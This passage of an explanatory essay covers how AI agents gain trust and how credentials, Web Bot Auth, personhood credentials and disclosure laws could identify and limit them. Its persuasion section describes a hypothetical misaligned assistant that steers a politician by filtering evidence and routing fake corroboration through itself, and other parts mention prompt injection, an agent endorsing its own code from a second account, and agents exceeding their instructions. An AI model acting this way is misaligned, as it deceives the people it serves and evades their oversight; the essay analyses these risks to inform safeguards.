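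*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) gives the most detailed description of what agents and people were asking for. Mehta and Deshkumar collected all 303 publicly visible task listings on 20 February. Posters had submitted 99 (33%) through channels meant for software and the rest through the website. People can also use the software channels, and agents can operate the website, so the 33% doesn't measure how many agents were hiring. Some listings do look automated, such as the 20 that one account posted, typically 28 seconds apart.

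The median pay was $25 per worker. Only 14 tasks required a worker to be at a particular place, although physical work was the site's main selling point. One of the software-channel listings was for delivering an item to a named place in Barcelona at an exact time. Between about 11% and 17% of the listings were for something abusive, such as help with fraud, depending on which of the study's counts one uses.

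Workers had no reliable way to tell whether an AI was hiring them. The site labelled 300 of the 303 posters "human", including every one that used a software channel. An agent on the site may therefore avoid, without lying, the penalty for disclosure that Luo and colleagues found in sales calls.

A list of offers doesn't show that people did the work. The site advertised 539,000 registered workers within two weeks, but 168 listings were still open and only 37 were marked "completed", a status posters could apply without hiring anybody. One of the researchers followed an Instagram page as a listing requested, sent proof and never got paid. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) describes a similar experience, in which a reporter tried for two days and earned nothing. The company's profile at the start-up investor Y Combinator mentions live deployments, including an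 AI-managed laundromat, but gives no independent evidence of how well they work.

The site holds payment in escrow, where a third party keeps the money until the worker has finished. This should let a worker accept a job from a stranger. It fails if a poster can get what it wants from applicants before formally hiring them, because no money is in escrow for an applicant. Workers who lose time this way will probably ask future posters for a record or a deposit, which would again make it hard for newcomers to hire, the problem escrow was meant to solve.

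Hiring a person also solves only part of the tenant's problem. Her agent could pay somebody to carry the sofa or queue at an office, and the payment would make up for the worker's doubts about who was asking. But the manager would know a hired courier no better than he knew the agent. To gain his trust through another person, the agent would have to recruit somebody he already knows. That person has more to lose by going along with a suspicious request than someone paid $25 to take a photo.

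### An assistant that people rely on

An agent can also gain influence over its own user. In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes imagines a reliable assistant that people consult on questions they can't check. They also let it summarise the news and filter what else reaches them, and they get locked in to the product. Barnes also argues from evolution that people aren't easily persuaded, but that argument concerns short contact with an untrusted party, so it doesn't apply here.

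Barnes adds that an AI can influence someone without changing their mind permanently, as long as it persuades them to trust it above other sources and to come back before the effect wears off. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the effect of a single conversation halved about every two and a half months, assuming it faded at a steady rate over about seven months. Someone who talks to an assistant every day would lose almost none of the effect between conversations, though they might notice if the assistant kept returning to the same subject.

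A later essay on persuasive misaligned AIs, the one that rejects the comparison to a door-to-door salesman, imagines an AI assisting a politician. He once ignored its warning about a bill, and the warning proved right, with serious consequences. Now the AI tells him that his longest-serving adviser is undermining him. A think-tank report, emails from voters and a remark by his chief of staff all seem to confirm this, but each traces back to the same AI. When he asks for the other side, it shows him the weakest counterarguments.

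The AI in this story has influence because its past advice worked and because it chooses what the politician sees. Its eloquence matters very little. Choosing what he sees can change his beliefs a lot, even if every item is true. Suppose he starts at 50% on whether the adviser is disloyal, and there are ten equally strong pieces of evidence, five on each side, each of which should double or halve the odds. If he saw all ten, he would stay at 50%. If the assistant passes on four against the adviser and one in his favour, the politician should reach odds of 8 to 1, or 89%, that the adviser is disloyal. He could correct for the filter only if he knew about it.

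The essay assumes that the AI wants to mislead and that nobody has taken precautions. It claims only that such an AI could get people to do something slightly outside what they would normally consider, and says the AI probably could not persuade them of plain absurdities.

### What a good record proves

A record of good advice is strong evidence that an assistant is competent but weak evidence that it is loyal. Suppose a new assistant answers a user's first 20 questions correctly. An accurate assistant would almost certainly do this, but one that is right 80% of the time would do it only about 1% of the time.

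| What the assistant might be | At the start | After 20 correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Honest and accurate | 45% | 81% |
| Honest but right only 80% of the time | 45% | 1% |
| Accurate, but ready to mislead her on one important question | 10% | 18% |

After 20 correct answers, the user has good reason to rely on the agent more for everyday questions. Yet the chance that it will mislead her when it matters has risen from 10% to 18%, because the answers ruled out incompetence but not the possibility that it is behaving well until it has a reason to deceive her. The maintainer of xz faced the same problem with Jia Tan. It is natural, but mistaken, to treat the 20 answers as proof of good intentions.

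People seem to extend trust in this way, at least on small matters, since a record of helpful advice made the AI adviser in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* more persuasive. But that result comes from brief encounters with an unfamiliar AI, so it can't show how months of use would affect trust. Surveys that ask whether people trust AI can't fill this gap, because someone who says he distrusts AI may still regularly let it sort his inbox.

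### Why reliance may not be enough

People rely on many things without being willing to give up much for them. A driver may follow every direction from a navigation app but refuse to send it $500. On this view, users trust an assistant only for the kinds of jobs it has done well. They can also switch to another product or check the assistant's advice against a second one. Barnes herself expected such assistants to take several years to spread. She also expected developers to train them on customers' approval, which tends to produce systems that tell people what they want to hear. Such an assistant would be better at strengthening its user's opinions than at changing them.

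Another reason for doubt is that human experts often exaggerate the threats in their own technical field, and politicians still manage to work with them. The essay's defenders answer that a human expert covers one subject and has rivals, and that politicians do most of the checking themselves. An AI assistant could advise thousands of officials on every subject and also summarise the evidence they would use to check its advice.

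The navigation example is weaker than it looks, because an assistant rarely has to ask for a sacrifice. The politician who dismisses his adviser thinks he is protecting himself, and the tenant who approves a payment thinks she is paying for her move. The outcome depends on whether people notice that a request departs from the assistant's usual work and then look for evidence the assistant didn't supply. The reply is strongest for obvious sacrifices, such as handing over savings, and weakest for routine approvals.

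### Findings that would settle the disagreement

A long trial could test the two views. Researchers could give several hundred people an assistant for six months, then have it recommend something harmless but mistaken that they couldn't easily check. New users would receive the same recommendation. If the experienced users followed it much more often, even with $100 of their own money at stake, then service can earn credibility that strangers lack. If the gap disappeared once money was at stake, reliance on a product would be as narrow as the sceptics claim.

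The trial should also record how users check a recommendation that surprises them. If most ask a colleague or a rival product, the assistant's control over information is limited. But users could keep believing a false claim for a long time because of the assistant's good record if most of them only ask it to check again.

When an agent relies on trust lent by its principal, the most useful figure would be how often people call the principal before acting on an unusual request from her real address. The FBI's advice to call back applies to requests from new numbers and platforms, so it doesn't cover an agent using its principal's own mailbox. If managers, clerks and accountants called back half the time, a principal would soon learn that her agent was exceeding its instructions. If they called back one time in 50, the agent could make 34 such requests and the chance that anyone had asked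 her about one would still be less than even.

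## Credentials for agents and proofs of personhood

An agent credential is a cryptographically signed statement of which agent is acting, for whom and with what permission. It could show the building manager exactly what the tenant had authorised, so he wouldn't need to ring her before acting on her agent's request. The credential identifies who is responsible for the agent, whereas a proof of personhood shows that a real and distinct human is behind an account without necessarily revealing who.

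### From the tenant's permission to a signed request

Besides the secret key that produces cryptographic signatures, a signer has a matching key that it publishes so that anyone can check them. In the tenant's case, a full system would work like this:

1. An issuer, such as her bank or the company that runs her agent, verifies who she is.
2. She approves a credential that names her, the agent, the actions it can take and an expiry time. It might let the agent book the goods lift for Friday morning and expire at noon that day.
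3. The agent signs each request with its own secret key and attaches the credential.
4. The manager's software checks the signatures against the published keys and checks that the credential covers the request.
5. The manager applies his own policy. He might accept lift bookings from any agent with a valid credential, but still ring the tenant about anything involving her front door.
6. If the tenant changes her mind, she or the issuer revokes the credential, and software that checks for revocations stops accepting it.

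*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that would let a third party verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific human, and that this person has given it the necessary permissions. The system extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, existing standards that let people, for example, give an app access to their calendar without sharing their password.

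Limiting what a credential covers addresses a weakness of borrowed trust. If the tenant's agent has to use a credential that covers only the lift, the manager's software can reject the agent's request to let a visitor into her flat, and nobody has to ring her to check.

Limits can also protect the principal from an agent's incompetence. South and colleagues imagine a doctor's agent that can read only text. It logs in to a patient portal with ordinary credentials and receives the whole file, including a video assessment that it can't process, so its diagnosis leaves the video out. If the credential had listed the agent's limitations, the portal could have prompted a human to review the video.

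*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes identifying agents by giving an ID to each instance of a system, which is roughly one user's session with it, much as each aircraft has a tail number. The ID could link to safety evaluations, past incidents or the instance that created this one. Such details would have helped the matplotlib maintainers, because MJ Rathbun's operator kept switching models under one username. An ID that recorded the model would have shown each switch, if the operator reported it truthfully.

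### What a valid signature proves

Chan and colleagues list four conditions for trusting an ID. It must arrive unaltered, come from its claimed issuer and belong to the instance that presents it, and the recipient must trust the issuer. Cryptography can help with the first three, but the recipient still has to decide whether to trust the person or organisation that issued the ID. That is easier than judging every agent separately if a few issuers serve thousands of agents.

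The name in a credential is only as reliable as the check behind it. South and colleagues would allow a credential to be based on either a robust digital identity or just an email account. With an email account, anyone who breaks into the tenant's inbox can give an agent a valid credential in her name. A credential tied to Nathan Giovannini's Fedora account would have had the same weakness if somebody else was using his login.

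A valid signature also doesn't show that an agent is honest, competent or free from manipulation. In a prompt injection, an agent reads a web page or message containing instructions and follows them as though they came from its principal. The agent still has its key, so its requests carry valid signatures. But if its credential lets it spend at most $250 on a van, a misled agent can't lose more than $250.

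A signature doesn't prove that an AI is acting. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that an ordinary script can also use an authenticated agent identity. This matters little to the manager, who wants to know who is responsible for the request, but it matters for a service meant to admit only AI agents.

### Web Bot Auth

Web Bot Auth covers much less than the full system, but several large internet companies already support it. It is a draft standard being developed at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the internet's technical standards body. Engineers at Cloudflare and Google wrote the current draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026).

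Under this draft, an agent's provider publishes its keys at a web address. Each signed request includes that address, the time of signing and an expiry time. The website fetches the keys and checks the signature. It can then treat the address as the agent's name and use it to recognise, limit or block the agent. The name stays the same when the provider replaces its keys.

Meunier and Major state that a valid signature doesn't establish who operates the agent, whether it is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. The signature needn't cover the text of a message either. They also advise against tying a key to an individual, because websites could use it to track that person. The manager could therefore learn which company's agent had written to him, but not whether the tenant had sent the message. South and colleagues' system would let him find out, but the tenant would lose some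 privacy.

The draft has no way to revoke a key immediately. A provider can remove a stolen key from its published list, but websites will accept the key until they refresh their saved copies of the list. If those copies last a day, as in the draft's example, a thief has up to a day to use the key, which is long enough for an attack that takes only one quick act.

An agent can also abandon its web address and start again at another. Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this, because they designed the protocol for honest agents that want websites to recognise them. An address is therefore the kind of easily replaced pseudonym that Friedman and Resnick studied, so a cautious website will treat new addresses less favourably until they have a record of good behaviour. A companion draft, the IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would give websites lists of agents' addresses and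 a card describing each agent.

The IETF's Web Bot Auth group started work on 23 October 2025 and planned to submit an authentication specification for approval by 30 April 2026. The specification was still a working draft on 1 September 2026.

Companies have started to use it anyway. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* announced a category of "signed agents" that began with ChatGPT agent, Block's Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser. Akamai, which also protects websites from unwanted traffic, lets customers allow, challenge, delay or block agents with valid signatures.

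*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 agents published in February 2026, found that only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. It also found that the developers of seven agents published stable technical details that websites could use to recognise the agents, while six agents explicitly presented themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers. For 21 of the 30, it found no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AIs.

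It isn't clear how much a signature helps an agent access websites. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, advertises that signing reduces the number of CAPTCHAs its customers' agents encounter, but also warns that websites can still block signed agents. No one seems to have measured the effect independently. Researchers could do so by sending the same agent to several hundred websites with and without a signature, then counting the CAPTCHAs and refusals.

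A signature could make an agent easier to block. Cloudflare gives its own signed browser service a bot score of 1, which marks its traffic as certainly automated. A website that blocks all low scores will block the service unless the site makes an exception for signed agents.

### Payment networks and public registries

Some financial firms use the phrase "know your agent" for checks on which agent is acting and for whom, by analogy with know-your-customer checks. In October 2025, the card network Visa announced a Trusted Agent Protocol, which uses similar signatures to show merchants that they are dealing with an approved shopping agent. A card network is well placed to do this because a bank has already verified the cardholder. The network's approval could reassure the van driver about his fee far more than any message from the agent.

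ERC-8004, a 2025 proposal for the Ethereum blockchain, would put agents' records in public registries that no single company controls. One registry identifies agents, another collects feedback about them, and a third records independent checks of their work. A platform couldn't delete a record on the blockchain the way LinkedIn could take away Kyle Law's following by banning the agent. But the feedback is still vulnerable to Sybil attacks.

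*AICID* (2026) describes a prototype registry for AI systems that contribute to scientific papers. Each system gets a permanent identifier and a public page that lists its name, type, base model and version, human operator and published work. Journals could ask for the identifier at submission. If software projects did the same and the registry verified the operators, a maintainer in Shambaugh's position would know whom to hold responsible for an agent's attack.

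Anyone who requires such IDs has to decide how much they should reveal. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) asks when an ID should link to information that identifies the user, and how to stop attackers from using IDs to target particular agents and their users. Chan and colleagues would include a user's identity only where the stakes are high, such as when a company's AI controls critical infrastructure. In early 2026, NIST, the American standards institute, asked for comments on how organisations should identify agents and control their permissions.

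### One credential per person

Agent credentials can't stop someone from running agents that pretend to be people, because those agents won't present them. A website can instead ask for evidence that a real person is behind an account. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes how people could provide this evidence anonymously. An issuer must give each person at most one credential, and the holder must appear under a different pseudonym on each website, so that nobody can link her accounts through the credential even if the websites and the issuer pool their records.

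To get a credential, a person might show an issuer her passport or appear in person. The issuer checks that she doesn't already have one of its credentials and sends a new one to her phone. When a website later asks for proof, her phone can combine a secret in the credential with the website's name to produce a code. The same website always gets the same code, so she can't sign up twice. Other websites get different codes that nobody can match to the first. The phone also supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the code comes from a valid credential without revealing anything else.

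The design relies on two things that Adler and colleagues think AI can't do: pass as a person offline and break modern cryptography. Getting better at solving puzzles therefore doesn't bring an agent any closer to having a credential. But if an issuer accepts a selfie and a photo of an identity document instead of checking people offline, better image generators will weaken its check just as they weaken a bank's.

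A personhood credential also gives its holder a free name that they can't replace. In Friedman and Resnick's analysis, this is better than waiting periods or entry fees. If the removals site bans a driver for stealing furniture, he can't come back under a new name, even though the site never learns who he is.

### Fifty people, fifty accounts

Suppose an operator wants 50,000 accounts on a website that allows one account per credential and accepts credentials from only one issuer. If the operator recruits 50 people to get credentials and hand over their accounts, it gets 50 accounts. If the website accepts three issuers, each recruit can get one credential from each, and the operator gets 150 accounts. In both cases, the number of people the operator can recruit limits the number of accounts, and better AI doesn't directly raise that limit.

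At $20 per recruit, 50 accounts would cost $1,000 and 50,000 would cost $1 million. By comparison, 50,000 phone numbers would cost $100,000 at the earlier price of $2 each. A large operation is also hard to keep secret. If each recruit has an independent 1% chance of reporting the scheme, the chance that at least one does is about 39% with 50 recruits and practically 100% with 50,000.

The cap can protect a reputation system even if it lets some false accounts through. In the earlier example, 20 fake customers raised a driver's average rating from 3 stars to 4.3. If he could recruit only two people, they would raise it to about 3.3.

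A personhood credential doesn't exclude AI, since a verified person can let an agent run her account. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that someone could let an AI use a verified dating profile for a romance scam, but they argue that one false profile does less harm than many running in parallel. A website that wants only human users would still have to look for signs of automation, such as accounts active at all hours.

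If sites required a personhood credential for each account, an agent with no human helper could not open one unless it stole or bought a credential. In July 2026, the Mythos 5 agent needed one account to propose its code and another to endorse it. If GitHub had had this requirement, the agent would have needed credentials from two people. But limiting the number of accounts does little to stop an agent that needs to borrow only one, for example to get a goods lift unlocked once.

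### Lending, theft and sale

People will have reason to sell their credentials if buyers pay well. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to emerge if a website lets people open unlimited accounts with one credential. Workers would verify one account after another and pass them to bots, much as they already solve CAPTCHAs for a fraction of a cent. If the website limits accounts per credential, a seller gives up more with each sale, because she may then be unable to open an account for herself.

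Issuers can also make credentials expire or ask holders to verify themselves again. If an operator paid 50 recruits $5 each to do this every month, it would spend $3,000 a year. But honest holders would have to verify themselves every month too. An issuer faces a similar trade-off when somebody reports a lost phone. Replacing credentials too readily lets people collect extra ones, but making replacement hard may cut an honest person off from services she needs.

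### Exclusion, privacy and issuers' power

According to Adler and colleagues, about 850 million people have no official identification document, and 3.3 billion have no official digital identity they can use for online transactions. Personhood credentials based on government documents would initially exclude many of these people. Refugees would find it particularly hard to get or keep a credential. Issuers that accept other evidence could help some of these people use services that exclude them today.

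Even people with credentials may worry about using them. The design prevents websites from linking accounts through the credential, but websites can still track people through their browsers. A dishonest website could also falsely tell users that they must upload a passport to renew their credentials. And if readers start to dismiss unverified accounts, people who prefer to stay unverified may lose credibility without having done anything wrong.

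Issuers would have considerable power. A hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents and then treat their lack of credentials as a reason to doubt them. An issuer could also secretly create credentials for people who don't exist. The privacy protections could make this hard to detect, because nobody can trace an account back to a particular credential. Adler and colleagues recommend independent audits and several competing issuers, although each additional issuer raises the number of accounts one person can open.

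The best-known proof of personhood is World ID, which scans a person's irises to check that they haven't registered before. Adler and colleagues reported that the project, then called Worldcoin, had 6 million sign-ups in July 2024. A rival, Proof of Humanity, had about 17,000 members in 2022. The Canadian province of British Columbia issues a similar credential. Six million is about one in a thousand internet users, so a website that required World ID in 2024 would have excluded nearly everyone, though its membership has probably changed a lot since then.

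World ID has also run into the problems of privacy and power that Adler and colleagues describe. Several governments restricted its data collection, though some later lifted their restrictions. Sam Altman co-founded both Tools for Humanity, the company that led World ID's development, and OpenAI, which he runs. World ID is meant to distinguish people from software, a task that OpenAI's technology makes harder. The paper's first two authors each worked at OpenAI or had ties to it, but the paper states that it doesn't endorse World ID or any other system.

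### Agents backed by an unnamed person

People could use personhood credentials to vouch for their agents without revealing their names. Adler and colleagues imagine a marketplace where AI assistants negotiate sales. An assistant can show that a real person has vouched for it, and users can filter out assistants that don't. If a verified assistant cheats, the marketplace can temporarily suspend that person's credential so that she can't use it to vouch for another assistant. The marketplace could also tell when one buyer is using several verified agents to make low offers and convince a seller that her goods are worth less.

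This would suit the removals site, where the driver needs some assurance about payment but doesn't need the tenant's name. It wouldn't satisfy the building manager, who has to know that the request comes from the tenant of flat 12. It would also be little help to a victim who wants compensation, because she can't sue someone she can't identify.

South and colleagues propose letting websites reserve some spaces for people while admitting agents that act for verified humans. The two credentials can therefore work together, with the proof of personhood limiting how many agents can appear as backed by different people and the agent credential limiting what each agent can do.

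### Laws that require disclosure

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this is already obvious. The rule seems meant for systems like an agent that sends strangers plausible messages, since the recipient can't tell from a well-written message that software produced it.

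California's 2018 bot law is narrower. It forbids using a bot to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or sale, or to influence their vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot avoids liability. The law could apply if an agent posed as a human to hire a van, but probably not if it did so to get a lift unlocked.

Such laws mostly require that people be told they are dealing with an AI, but not whose AI it is. The label alone doesn't help the manager decide whether the tenant authorised the request, and it can make him less willing to listen, as disclosure did in sales calls. An agent credential would add the information an honest agent needs to make him willing to listen again. The laws also do little to stop an operator who is willing to break them and expects to stay anonymous.

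### Amazon v. Perplexity

A website may want to identify an agent so that it can keep it out. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet with an assistant that can shop for its user. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products did not have permission to use the Amazon store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to include a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant.

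Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal law against unauthorised access to computers, and a similar California law. In March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney temporarily sided with Amazon, finding strong evidence that Perplexity had entered customers' password-protected accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser* reports that she ordered Perplexity to stay out of those accounts and destroy its copies of Amazon's data while the case continued. The appeals court suspended the order during its review.

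On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit overturned the injunction. It was the first federal appeals court to consider how the CFAA applies to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The outcome depended on who was accessing Amazon's computers, and the court concluded that it was probably the user, with the assistant's help. The assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the store. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes the court's observation that the assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" and relies on the user's direction.

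The decision lets an agent rely on its user's standing even when the website objects. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which had joined two civil-liberties organisations in urging the court to reject Amazon's broader reading of the law, welcomes the decision in *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*. But the court considered only whether to keep a preliminary injunction. It limited its ruling to the facts before it and set no general rule for AI agents, as Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction* explains.

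The court also did not order Amazon to serve agents. Amazon can still try to detect and block them, which is easier when they identify themselves. The ruling may therefore leave developers with less reason to identify their agents, since it reduces the legal risk if a website catches an unidentified one. Websites that want agents to sign their requests will probably have to offer something in return, such as fewer CAPTCHAs.

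### What a missing signature reveals

If honest agents gain from signing, a website might infer that an unsigned agent has something to hide. Adler and colleagues make this argument about agents that could prove they have a trustworthy principal. Meunier and Major, however, think a website can learn nothing about a sender from an unsigned request. Both views can be right, because the inference depends on whether the website already knows that the sender is an agent.

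Suppose that 9,000 people, 800 honest agents and 200 harmful agents visit a website, and that people and harmful agents never sign. The table shows how likely an unsigned visitor is to be a harmful agent.

| Honest agents that sign | Any unsigned visitor | Unsigned visitor known to be an agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 20% |
| 50% | 2.1% | 33% |
| 95% | 2.2% | 83% |

A missing signature is weak evidence against a visitor who could be a person. It becomes strong evidence when the website has identified the visitor as an agent and most honest agents sign. Neither condition clearly holds today. Few agents signed in 2025, and *FP-Agent* (2026) notes that many agents use browsers with generic technical labels, so they look like ordinary visitors. Harmful agents can also sign from a new web address, which would make both a signature and its absence less informative.

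### Who gets in when websites refuse unsigned agents

A website can't refuse all unsigned traffic, because people don't sign their requests, so it has to guess which unsigned visitors are agents. Suppose half of the honest agents in the example sign, and the website refuses any unsigned visitor that its detection software flags as automated. If the software flags 80% of agents and 5% of people, as in the stricter case in the section on sign-up checks, the website will turn away 930 visitors.

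| Visitors | Number | Turned away |
|---|---|---|
| People | 9,000 | 450 |
| Honest agents that sign | 400 | 0 |
| Honest agents that don't sign | 400 | 320 |
| Harmful agents that don't sign | 200 | 160 |

Only 17% of the refused visitors are harmful, and nearly half are people. The website could let flagged people in if they show a personhood credential. If 90% of them have one, only 45 people will still lose access, but they will tend to lack documents or a suitable phone, or not trust any issuer.

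Agents from large companies stand to gain most, because websites will recognise their developers' names and those developers can afford to maintain keys. A programmer who runs an agent on her own computer can sign under Web Bot Auth without anyone's permission, but few websites will know her web address, so they may still treat her agent as an unproven newcomer. Companies that check signatures for thousands of websites also gain power, since an agent they don't recognise could lose access to all those websites at once. The most determined harmful operators may lose little, because they can sign from new addresses or recruit people to verify their accounts.

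Chan and colleagues recommend that services continue to admit agents without IDs, but perhaps limit how quickly those agents can carry out financial transactions. A removals site could similarly limit each unsigned account to 20 messages a day. The tenant's agent could still write to 20 drivers today, but an operator that wanted to reach 1,000 drivers from one account would need 50 days. If the site also required a personhood credential for each account, the operator couldn't avoid the wait by opening more accounts itself, but it could still reach all 1,000 in a day by recruiting 50 people to open accounts.
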